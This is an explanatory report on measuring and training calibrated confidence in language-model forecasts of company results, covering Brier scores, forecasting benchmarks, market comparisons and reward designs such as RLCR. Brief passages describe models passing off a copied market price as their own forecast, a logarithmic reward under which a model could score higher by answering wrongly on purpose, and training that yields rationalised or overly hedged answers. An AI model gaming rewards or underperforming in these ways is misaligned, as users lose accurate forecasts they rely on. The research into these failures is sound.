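The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes. An outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives Larkfield a 70% chance of meeting its guidance. If Larkfield succeeds, the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it fails, the forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. When the true chance is 70%, the average is:

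expected score = 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

If a model believes the probability is 70%, writing either 90% or 50% gives it an expected score of 0.25. On average, a model scores best by stating the probability it believes. A single score is very weak evidence, though, because a prediction of 90% scores better than one of 70% whenever Larkfield succeeds.

Now suppose that 60 out of 100 companies meet their guidance, and three models forecast all 100:

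| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for every company | Yes | 0.24 |
| 80% for 50 companies, of which 40 succeed, and 40% for the other 50, of which 20 succeed | Yes | 0.20 |
| 90% for every company | No | 0.33 |

The first model is calibrated but uninformative, because it only quotes the base rate. Suppose every share gains 10% on success and loses 20% on failure, as in the earlier example. Users of the first model never buy. Users of the second model buy the 50 shares with an 80% chance of success and expect to make 4% on each.

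A standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, separates these qualities:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Reliability, the penalty for poor calibration, is zero for the first two models and (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 for the third. Resolution, the credit for sorting companies into groups with different success rates, is 0.04 for the second model and zero for the others. That 0.04 accounts for the second model's entire advantage over the base rate.

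*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compares language models' forecasts with the base rate. The study took 3,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and asked six models for probabilities without letting them search for information. On questions that resolved after the end of June 2025, always quoting the base rate would have scored about 0.216, where lower is better. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, a statistically significant but small improvement. Of the two older Qwen models, one scored about the same as the base rate and the other scored worse. Newer Claude versions were no more accurate than the ones they replaced.

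The base rate was slightly harder to beat than it looks, because the researchers calculated it from the outcomes, which no forecaster could have known in advance. The models also had to answer from memory, unlike a chatbot with a search tool. Only 14 of the roughly 1,500 later questions were about finance, too few to support any conclusion about financial forecasts.

### AI systems and professional forecasters in late 2026

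ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems built for forecasting had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

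If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. These results don't prove equal accuracy, but the institute wrote that they fit parity better than outperformance.

Half of the benchmark's questions come from data series, including share prices from Yahoo! Finance. The other half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. By May, AI systems had matched superforecasters on the data questions, which suit a machine that can look up a long history and work out how often something happens. Cassi's system was the first named one to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions as well.

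Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from a single round in July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone, although research suggests that teams do better, and they had little chance to update their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The institute acknowledges that its comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for the fall of 2026. Until those results arrive, the finding applies only to how individual forecasters performed in 2024.

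Metaculus, a forecasting site, avoids this problem by testing AI systems against a current team of professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). Good Judgment had cited the professionals' "large margin" over language models at Metaculus as evidence for its side. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but by spring 2026 their lead had shrunk to 1.25.

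The best bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, but that these forecasters are usually specialised systems. He puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. A user who asks an ordinary chatbot about Larkfield may therefore get a weaker forecast than the leaderboards suggest, though a current model that searches well could still produce a good one.

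### What a price already contains

It is harder to predict whether Larkfield's shares will rise than whether the company will meet its guidance, because the share price already reflects how likely buyers and sellers think it is to do so.

Suppose the share costs $100 today and will be worth $110 if Larkfield succeeds or $80 if it fails. If investors ignore interest and want no extra return for taking risk, today's price is the average of the two values, weighted by the chance p that they give to success:

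100 = p × 110 + (1 − p) × 80

p = 20 ÷ 30 = 66.7%

This is the break-even probability from the earlier example, and under these assumptions it is also the market's forecast. If the market is right, buying the share earns nothing on average. The +1% expected return at a 70% chance exists only if the model has better information than other investors or uses the same information better. A model's forecasts of company guidance can therefore be well calibrated without helping someone trade the shares.

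Real share prices rarely give such a clear probability, because they reflect much more than one sales target and the user has only guessed the $110 and $80. Prediction market prices are easier to interpret. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 67 cents, the market's forecast is about 67%.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used such prices to analyse ForecastBench's market questions, for which entrants normally see the market price in their prompts. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market. None demonstrably beat it after Dominus allowed for a few of them doing well by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the market in tests without that allowance, which Dominus considers fair to leave out for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand. However, the superforecasters' result rests on only 57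 questions.

The comparison was harder on entrants than Dominus's summary suggests. They saw a price from ten days before their forecasts were due, but the scoring method uses the price on the due date, which was more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the older price). Even so, 204 of 273 leaderboard entries would have scored at least as well by copying the older price.

The institute also runs simpler models of its own with and without the price. These models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so on balance the models' adjustments to the price lowered the score.

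A model can look like a skilled forecaster just by repeating the market price. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market's accuracy in predicting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. According to its explanations, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. A user who already knows the market's forecast learns nothing from hearing it again and may mistake it for a second opinion.

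A model's forecast can be useful even if it is less accurate than the market price, as long as it contains information the price lacks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that on heavily traded prediction markets, prices were more accurate than its AI system, but a mixture that gave the system about a third of the weight was more accurate than either. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found that in markets where people bet on what executives will say in earnings calls, a cautious mixture of the price and a model's forecast consistently beat the price alone.

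If the same weights applied to Larkfield, combining a market forecast of 66.7% with a model forecast of 70% would give 67.8%. The expected return from buying would drop from 1% to about 0.3%, and trading costs could easily exceed that.

### Forecasts of share returns

Evidence from share trading is less encouraging than the results on events. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) let six small and mid-sized models trade shares in 56 large American companies in replays of 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. None of the 91 runs earned a significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio earned from movements in the whole market and in broad groups such as growth shares. Those movements accounted for 78% of the return in the median run. When Wang compared each decision with the same trade in random shares from the same sector, the decisions ranked at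 the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill.

A second experiment tested a question very close to the Larkfield one. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026), five models decided whether to buy, bet against or avoid a share before each of 598 earnings announcements. They could see recent headlines, prices, competitors' results and trades by company insiders. None did better than buying before every announcement, which earned 0.18% each time after costs, almost all of it in 2020. The largest current models might do better, but a developer would need to show that they do.

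Language models' numerical forecasts of returns tend to be too high and to extend recent trends. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o up to ten years of a share's monthly returns and asked it to forecast the next month's. Over 10,000 such cases, its forecasts averaged 2.2%, while actual returns averaged 1.15%. Compounded over a year, those averages give gains of about 30% and 15%. The model also ranked shares higher if they had recently done well, although in that sample worse weeks tended to follow good ones.

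*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) confirms that language models tend to extrapolate from recent returns. Other things being equal, a share whose latest monthly return was 10 percentage points higher received a forecast about 4 points higher for the next month. A chatbot with this bias would forecast the highest returns for Larkfield just after its shares had jumped.

GPT-4o was better at judging how much returns vary. Its 80% ranges contained the result 76.9% of the time, much better than finance chiefs had managed in an earlier survey. A user could have done slightly better without a model by taking the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the share's past returns, which would have contained 79.0% of the results.

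Models set less reliable ranges when they aren't given past data showing how much a quantity varies. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions about future events and let them search a collection of older news. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the answer 79.1% of the time, and the worst managed 61.5%. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that models' 99% ranges on estimation questions contained the true value only 65% of the time. A model's 90% range for Larkfield's revenue is therefore likely to be too narrow.

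Counting hits isn't enough, because a model could capture every answer by giving absurdly wide ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko use a score that also penalises width. For a 90% range, the basic version is:

interval score = width + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside the range

Suppose Larkfield's revenue turns out to be $470 million. In millions of dollars, a range of 480–510 scores 230, which is its width of 30 plus 20 times the 10 it missed by. Ranges of 460–520 and 0–1,000 contain the outcome, so they score only their widths, 60 and 1,000. Lower is better, so 460–520 has the best score. The benchmark applies this formula to logarithms so that questions about billions don't outweigh questions about single digits.

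A language model should give a range with its prediction even when other models give similar figures. In *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026), AI models predicted that the American stock market would return an average of 6.80% a year, close to the 7.13% that retail investors expected. But the models' answers had a standard deviation of only 0.87 percentage points, compared with 3.96 for the investors' answers. A user who gets almost the same figure from three chatbots could easily think the return is more certain than it is.

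### Outcomes in the training data

A model can appear to forecast well because it has already seen the result. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In feature leakage, the information supplied for a forecast includes something from after the decision. In parametric leakage, the model learned the outcome during training.

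Imprecise timestamps can cause feature leakage. Wang used 2026 data to test a rule of buying a share after headlines about good results or a raised outlook and betting against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of those headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the test included trades on news that had not yet been published. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

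To measure parametric leakage, Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. In the earnings experiment, the same model received only each company's ticker symbol and the dates. It predicted the direction correctly for 59.2% of announcements before its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, and 53.3% afterwards.

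Researchers can hide company names and dates to make it harder for a model to recall what happened. When *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) did this for Chinese shares, exposure to the market and to broad investment styles explained most of the models' returns. One model's skill at picking shares was close to zero, and the others' was negative. Masking makes a test of chatbots less realistic, though, because users name the company and a good answer depends on knowing which one it is.

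The safest way to test a model's forecasts is to collect them before the outcomes exist, because a developer can't know in advance which answers the model has memorized. Memorization doesn't always inflate a score. The Claude models that Li and colleagues tested did no better on questions that resolved before the end of 2024 than on later ones.

### A test for hedges

A developer could use the following procedure to find out whether a chatbot's hedges about company results deserve trust:

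1. **Collect predictions.** Put questions to the chatbot in the words that users would choose and save each full reply with its date. Define success beforehand, such as reported revenue of at least $500 million.
2. **Convert the hedges.** Assign each phrase a spread of probabilities based on how people understand it.
3. **Wait for the outcomes.** Score every saved prediction, including the embarrassing ones.
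4. **Plot the hit rates.** For each phrase, compare how often the predictions came true with the probabilities that the phrase conveys.
5. **Compare with the market.** Score the price from the moment of each reply on the same questions.

The second step follows *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024), which represents each phrase as a probability distribution. In one of its examples, "maybe" is a Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetrical hump centred on 50%. About 30% of the distribution lies between 40% and 60%, so a prediction worded with "maybe" counts as 0.30 of a prediction in that band. The rest of its weight is split equally between the bands above and below.

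A reliability diagram plots how often predictions come true against the confidence they convey. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident model's falls below it.

The method also works for people. Wang and colleagues compared radiologists' reports on 2,662 chest X-rays with more detailed scans of the same patients. The radiologists tended to be underconfident when they used phrases such as "possibly" and overconfident when they used phrases such as "likely".

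A developer can also use the diagram to calculate which phrases to replace, for example by changing 30% of a model's uses of "likely" to "maybe". Such changes cut GPT-4o's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but didn't improve it on science questions, where it was already 0.07. Replacing phrases can't help a model tell strong companies from weak ones.

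GPT-4o supplied the phrases and their distributions for these language-model tests, and they produced better scores than a survey of human readers did. A developer who cares about what investors understand should use the human survey, even if the scores are worse.

The last step should use a market price from a time when the model could have had the same information. A prediction market's final price isn't a fair comparison because it reflects news that arrived long after the model answered. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) tested models that relied on their training data alone, and compared each with the last price before its training cutoff where one existed. For a chatbot that searches the web, the fair comparison is the price when it replied. If no prediction market covers Larkfield's guidance, the developer can at least compare the forecasts with the base rate and check whether shares the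 model favoured beat similar shares after costs.

### How many forecasts the test needs

Suppose the predictions that a model calls "likely" come true 70% of the time, and the developer wants to rule out a true hit rate of 60%. A common standard is a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power. Such a test would wrongly reject 60% in only 5% of cases if 60% were the true rate, and would correctly reject it in 80% of cases if the true rate were 70%. The standard approximation for the number of forecasts, n, is:

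n = [(1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)]²

n = [(0.960 + 0.385) ÷ 0.1]² ≈ 181

The developer therefore needs about 180 independent forecasts to test "likely" alone. Testing six phrases to the same standard would take more than 1,000. Distinguishing 70% from Larkfield's break-even point of 66.7% would take about 1,500 forecasts for a single phrase, because halving the margin of error quadruples the number of forecasts needed.

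These figures assume that forecasts succeed or fail independently, but forecasts about companies often don't. If the model predicts in October that 180 industrial companies are "likely" to meet their guidance and a recession begins in November, most of them may miss together. The resulting hit rate would be very low, mainly because of one event. In a boom, an overconfident model could have an excellent hit rate for the same reason.

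A rough correction uses the correlation between outcomes, ρ:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a modest correlation of 0.1, 180 forecasts from one quarter are worth 180 ÷ 18.9, or about 10 independent ones. Adding more companies barely helps, since even a million forecasts from that quarter would be worth no more than 10. If the developer instead collected 20 forecasts a quarter and different quarters were independent, each quarter's forecasts would be worth about 7. Collecting the equivalent of 180 independent forecasts would then take about 26 quarters, or six and a half years, and the model would be obsolete long before then.

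Developers can shorten the wait by asking about many industries, countries and kinds of events, so that fewer forecasts depend on the same shock. They should also group forecasts that share a date when they calculate the margin of error, as Wang did for the trading decisions. Comparing the model with the market on the same questions also helps, because an unexpected recession worsens both Brier scores, and part of its effect cancels out when the developer subtracts one from the other.

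## Training models to hedge accurately

Language models learn how to hedge during training, so a developer who wants a model to hedge differently can train it further with a different goal. Depending on the method, this changes the percentage the model states, the words it chooses or the conclusion a reader draws. Researchers have tested most of these methods on quiz questions. Only a few studies used questions resembling Larkfield's, and the closest found no improvement in revenue forecasts.

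### Why ordinary training distorts hedges

Modern models learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to a question, a program gives each reply a score called a reward, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. When the question has a known answer, the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

This reward does not depend on how the model words its answer. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, "It is certainly X" and "It might be X" both score 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model that guesses confidently therefore scores as well as one that admits it is guessing, and better than one that declines to answer.

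Damani, Puri and colleagues measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). They trained it on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and withheld one or both paragraphs for two thirds of them. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. But the trained model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and differed from its actual accuracy by 37 percentage points on average. On six other sets of questions, this calibration error grew from 40 points before training to 46 afterwards.

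Developers also train models on people's judgements of which reply is better. If the raters prefer confident text, the model will learn to sound confident. Raters plausibly do prefer it, since Price and Stone's students preferred an overconfident adviser, but those students were judging fictional advisers, not chatbot replies. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that models trained on human feedback tend to be poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that a simple rescaling of their probabilities corrects this. The training therefore seems to distort the probabilities without destroying the information in them. The finding doesn't show whether raters' preference for confidence causes the distortion.

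### Rewarding an honest number

Damani and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer, from 0 to 1. Correctness is 1 or 0, as before:

reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose that "Larkfield will meet its guidance" has a 70% chance of being right:

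| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.43 |

With the ordinary reward, all three replies would earn 0.7. With the new one, honesty earns the most. If p is the true chance and q the stated confidence, the general formula is:

expected reward = p² − (q − p)²

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model doesn't have to give less accurate answers to state its confidence accurately.

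This result does not hold for some other scoring rules. If the developer replaced the squared error with a logarithmic penalty, a model that has a 50% chance of being correct and honestly reports 50% confidence would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score 0, so the model could score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. The squared error avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1.

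RLCR cut the average calibration error on the two-paragraph questions from 37 points to 3, with nearly the same accuracy, 62.1%. In a separate run on mathematics, the error fell from 26 points to 10. Telling the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty cut the error on the two-paragraph questions only to 34 points, so most of the gain came from the reward.

A revenue forecast may need more than one answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to a list of candidate answers, each with its own confidence. For Larkfield, the list might contain "below $480 million", "$480–500 million" and "above $500 million". Training a model to give lists may make its top answer less accurate, though. On a medical test, the lists contained more correct diagnoses than repeated single answers did, but the top diagnosis was right 43% of the time, compared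 with 55% for a model trained to give only one.

RLCR still leaves models overconfident on unfamiliar questions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, try to reduce this by asking the model for a second number, its confidence in the reasoning behind the answer. They subtract a further penalty from the reward:

penalty if right = a × (answer confidence − reasoning confidence)²

penalty if wrong = b × (reasoning confidence)²

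The developer chooses the weights a and b. A right answer then gets the full reward only if the model assigns high confidence to both the answer and the reasoning, and a wrong answer is penalized more if the model assigned high confidence to the reasoning. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen3-8B had a calibration error of 17 points with this method and 22 with RLCR. For a version of Llama, the errors were 19 and 28 points. Both models were also slightly more accurate with this method than with RLCR.

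Some of this gain may come from lowering every stated confidence. With the extra penalty, stating the true probability no longer maximizes the expected reward. For an event with a 70% chance, the best stated confidence is about 69% if a and b are both 0.1, and about 58% if both are 1 (illustrative weights). Lowering confidence is useful for an overconfident model but would make a well-calibrated one too cautious.

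### Rewarding what the reader concludes

A reply can state the right percentage and still mislead, for example by burying "70%" in six paragraphs of praise for Larkfield's pumps. Band and colleagues therefore proposed rewarding the reader's forecast instead of the model's. Their training works as follows:

1. The model writes many paragraphs on the same subject. Another language model merges them into one, stating more confidence in a claim if more of the paragraphs contain it. The researchers train the original model to write such summaries directly.
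2. They train a simulated reader, a program that takes a paragraph and a question and gives a probability to each possible answer.
3. The model writes new paragraphs. Each one earns the logarithm of the probability that the simulated reader gives to the correct answer.

The last step would penalize the six paragraphs of praise. If Larkfield's true chance is 70% and readers infer 70%, the expected reward is −0.61. If the praise leads them to infer 90%, the expected reward falls to −0.76, even though the printed number is the same. Training would then make more balanced replies more likely.

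Band and colleagues applied this method to Llama 2 7B, using trivia questions, and asked people to forecast answers from the model's paragraphs. The readers' average calibration error was 16.3 points after the first step alone and 11.6 after the full training. The model was at least as accurate as a version trained only to get its facts right.

Unlike investors, these readers were working under an instruction from the researchers to ignore anything they already knew about the answer. Many of the model's statements of confidence were also plain percentages, which leave little room for interpretation. The experiment shows that training against a simulated reader can improve real readers' forecasts, but it is a weaker test of whether people interpret words such as "likely" the way the model uses them.

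Damani and colleagues describe a related 2024 method by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, in which a speaker model's reward depends on how confident it sounds to a listener model. The program that Tao and colleagues trained on human ratings of hedges could serve as a better simulated reader. Its readings were typically within about 7 points of people's average rating, while GPT-5's were off by about 14. A developer who uses a general language model as the reader may therefore train a chatbot that communicates better with other language models than with people.

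### Training the words

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that changes only how a model words its beliefs. It does not require knowing the correct answers. The researchers ask the model each question ten times to estimate its internal confidence, then choose a matching hedge from a fixed table. Another model works the hedge into the answer. They then train the original model on the hedged answers so that it learns to produce suitable hedges without answering ten times.

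The table follows research on how people interpret probability words. Its upper half is:

| Internal confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 40–55% | Possible |
| 55–70% | Likely |
| 70–80% | Quite likely |
| 80–90% | Very likely |
| 90–100% | Certain |

On a set of factual questions, the method raised the faithfulness score of OLMo2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78. A score of 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the model's internal confidence, and 1 means they match it perfectly. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised the score to only 0.58. *MetaFaith* (2025) also found limited gains from instructions, at most about 0.2 on the same scale. The training reduced OLMo2's accuracy by no more than 3.6 percentage points on any of three sets of questions.

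The table is too coarse for investors. Its band for "likely", like ICD 203's, includes Larkfield's break-even point. "Certain" covers a 91% chance, but few users who read that word would allow for a loss one time in eleven. A developer could use narrower bands or add the percentage. Eikema and colleagues also trained a version that gives a number, and it scored slightly higher than the version that uses words.

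The goal itself has a more serious limit. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful model can be confidently wrong, as GPT-4o would have been in its judgements of financial news.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, written by Yeh and colleagues in 2026, corrects the number before choosing the words. It doesn't retrain the model at all, but rewrites each answer afterwards. Yeh and colleagues collected hedges from several large models and had three smaller ones rate how confident each hedge sounded in a range of sentences. They then fitted a Beta distribution to the ratings, which records both the average interpretation and how far the interpretations agree:

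average = α ÷ (α + β)

agreement = α + β

Two phrases with the distributions Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both average 70%, but readings of the first typically differ from that average by about 14 percentage points and readings of the second by about 5.

The program estimates the model's confidence in an answer and corrects it using a record of how often earlier answers were right. If answers given with 90% confidence were right only 60% of the time, it lowers 90% to 60%. It then finds the phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected confidence distribution, and a language model rewrites the answer with them. In tests on five models and three sets of questions, this method reduced the calibration error of the wording by up to 58%. It also helped when the correction was based on one set of questions and tested on another, with average reductions of 12% to 62%.

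The lookup searches for a phrase with a matching spread. An investor close to a break-even point instead needs the phrase that people agree on most, because a phrase that readers interpret very differently will lead some of them into a bad trade. The ratings came from language models. Yeh and colleagues checked those models against Tao and colleagues' human ratings, but didn't test the rewritten answers on people.

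### Learning from events that have happened

None of these studies trained a model on forecasts of real events. The obvious next step is to have a model make such forecasts, wait for the outcomes and reward the forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to an event.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) avoided most of the wait for outcomes by training a model on questions whose answers were already known. They used news published before a given date to generate yes-or-no questions about what would happen next, in fields including politics, economics and company decisions. All the outcomes came after the end of the model's original training data. The model saw only the earlier news and gave a probability, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given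 to the actual outcome. A separate model with access to later news determined what had happened.

Turtel and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions. On 293 questions people had written for Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than answering 50% every time, to 0.179. Its calibration error fell from 22 points to 10. It also beat a model seven times its size without this training. The researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the system that generated the training questions, so they have an interest in the result. They didn't report separate figures for the economic or corporate questions.

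*Foresight Learning for SEC Risk Prediction* (2026), by the same team, applies the method to company risks. American companies list risks in their filings without saying how likely they are, and the safe harbour does not require them to. The researchers turned these risks into 6,109 dated questions about nearly 2,000 companies and found the answers in later filings. One question was whether DraftKings, a betting company, would disclose by June 2025 that a ban had ended its business in a state.

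On 500 later questions, training cut the calibration error from 14 points to 3, compared with 8 for GPT-5. The results varied a great deal by subject:

| Subject | Brier score before | Brier score after | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal and regulatory events | 0.174 | 0.109 | 41 |
| Strategic actions and transactions | 0.298 | 0.217 | 68 |
| Profitability and margins | 0.266 | 0.234 | 55 |
| Revenue and sales | 0.248 | 0.253 | 68 |

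Revenue was the only one of nine subjects in which the model didn't improve. Its revenue score after training was slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by always answering 50%. With 68 questions, the small decline could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement a developer would want for Larkfield. The task was difficult because the model saw only a summary of each company's risks, with no accounts or share prices, whereas a chatbot can look up Larkfield's nine-month revenue. The researchers suggest that a ban or a lawsuit is easier to predict because it either happens or doesn't, while financial results are a matter of degree. That explanation doesn't fit the guidance question very well, since $500 million is a clear threshold.

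*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) trained models to predict returns on shares in large American companies, using news and market data from before each decision. The untrained models predicted a gain in 69% to 76% of cases, while only 51% of the shares rose. Training reduced this optimism, and the larger of the two trained models outscored every leading model in the comparison. However, the training did not teach the models to express their confidence in each forecast.

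### Slow, noisy and related outcomes

Real outcomes are difficult to use as rewards because they take time to arrive and some aren't available when needed. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on next-day forecasts. Each evening the models forecast up to 500 events, and the researchers looked up the results 24 hours later. Calibration and accuracy improved over eight days, but the researchers discarded about 36% of the questions because no answer was available in time. If a model forecast Larkfield's annual revenue in January, its reward would come about a year later.

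The models in *FutureWorld* could also search prediction markets, so they may have learned, in part, to find the market's price and copy it.

A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If Larkfield's true chance of success is 70%, a reply that states 90% gets a better Brier score than one that states 70% whenever Larkfield succeeds, so seven times out of ten, training makes the overconfident reply more likely. The accurate reply scores better only on average, because when Larkfield fails, its penalty is 0.49 and the overconfident reply's is 0.81. A popular training algorithm called GRPO can remove this advantage. It normally divides the rewards by how much they vary among replies to the same question. With two replies, every win then counts equally, so training favors the overconfident reply, which wins more often. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025)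 dropped this division for that reason, and added a filter for gibberish and a rule for stopping early, so that training remained stable over more than 100,000 events.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out another kind of noise in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*. Bad reasoning reaches the right answer to a yes-or-no question about half the time, and training then reinforces it. They instead used questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, which makes lucky guesses rarer. However, they left out questions with numerical answers, which excludes most company results. Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise what happened. Such a model might give plausible reasons for Larkfield's success that had little to do with its chances.

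One way to reduce the noise is to train the model to predict a market price instead of the outcome. If the market gives Larkfield 67%, the model gets a higher reward the closer its prediction is to 67%, whatever happens later. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that training on prices was steadier but was dropped in favor of real outcomes because it introduced limits and biases. A model trained only on prices also can't learn where the market is wrong.

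Outcomes that depend on the same events are as much of a problem in training as in testing. All the training questions in *Future-as-Label* date from a seven-month period. If the economy did well in those months, a model could learn that companies usually succeed and make overly optimistic predictions in a recession. Han and colleagues removed questions with similar wording, but differently worded questions, such as one about pump sales and one about mortgage defaults, can still have the same answer when interest rates jump.

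A developer can get more training signal from each outcome by asking the model for several forecasts before it happens. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up the scores for successive forecasts of the same event. If the model gave Larkfield 70% in October and didn't lower the figure after a customer cancelled in November, its later forecasts would lose reward. This directly trains the model to revise old forecasts, though it doesn't add independent outcomes.

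### Number, word or reader

The methods change different parts of a reply, and few of them have had any financial test:

| Method | What it corrects | Test on financial predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration rewards, with or without confidence in the reasoning | The stated number | None |
| Training against a simulated reader | The reader's inference | None |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | The word, to match the model's internal confidence | None |
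| Rewriting with a lexicon of phrases | The number, then the word | None |
| Training on news events | The stated number | Some economic and corporate questions, with no separate results |
| Training on company filings | The stated number | Yes, with no gain for revenue |
| Training on share returns | The predicted return | Yes, with gains |

A developer could combine the two approaches, for example by training the model on real events to produce the number and then choosing the word from a lexicon. Retraining the model might even be unnecessary, since a separate program can correct overconfident numbers afterwards. Xu and colleagues call for comparing the two approaches with the same data, model and computing budget.

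### How the training can fail

A model may learn to give every company the base rate as a safe answer. A squared-error reward favours telling companies apart, but the incentive is weak on hard questions. Under RLCR's reward, an answer that accurately states its 5% chance of being right earns only 0.05² = 0.0025 on average, barely more than writing "unknown" with 0% confidence. Chandak and colleagues found that this kind of reward, used alone, discouraged models from exploring possible answers to hard questions, so they added a separate reward for being right. If a right answer earns one extra point, the average reward for the 5% answer rises to 0.0525, a much stronger incentive to attempt an answer.

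A high average score can also hide excessive hedging. Of the three versions of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning that Eikema and colleagues tested, the one that states confidence as a number had the highest faithfulness score. Yet it never stated a confidence above 80% on the 932 test questions, and it did worst relative to the untrained model on questions where the model's internal confidence was high.

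Calibration can also get worse when the subject changes. After RLCR, the average calibration error was 3 points on familiar questions but 21 on unfamiliar ones. An error of 21 points was about half the untrained model's, but six times the 3.3 points between 70% and Larkfield's break-even point. Damani and colleagues also showed a model 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty before training it on mathematics. The model was then better calibrated on other subjects, but its accuracy there fell from 47.8% to 43.8%.

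More encouragingly, a forecasting model that Chandak and colleagues trained only on news events also became better calibrated on science and general-knowledge questions. Training on general-knowledge questions may not improve forecasts in the same way, because a model can learn to recognise which facts it doesn't know without learning how often companies miss their targets.

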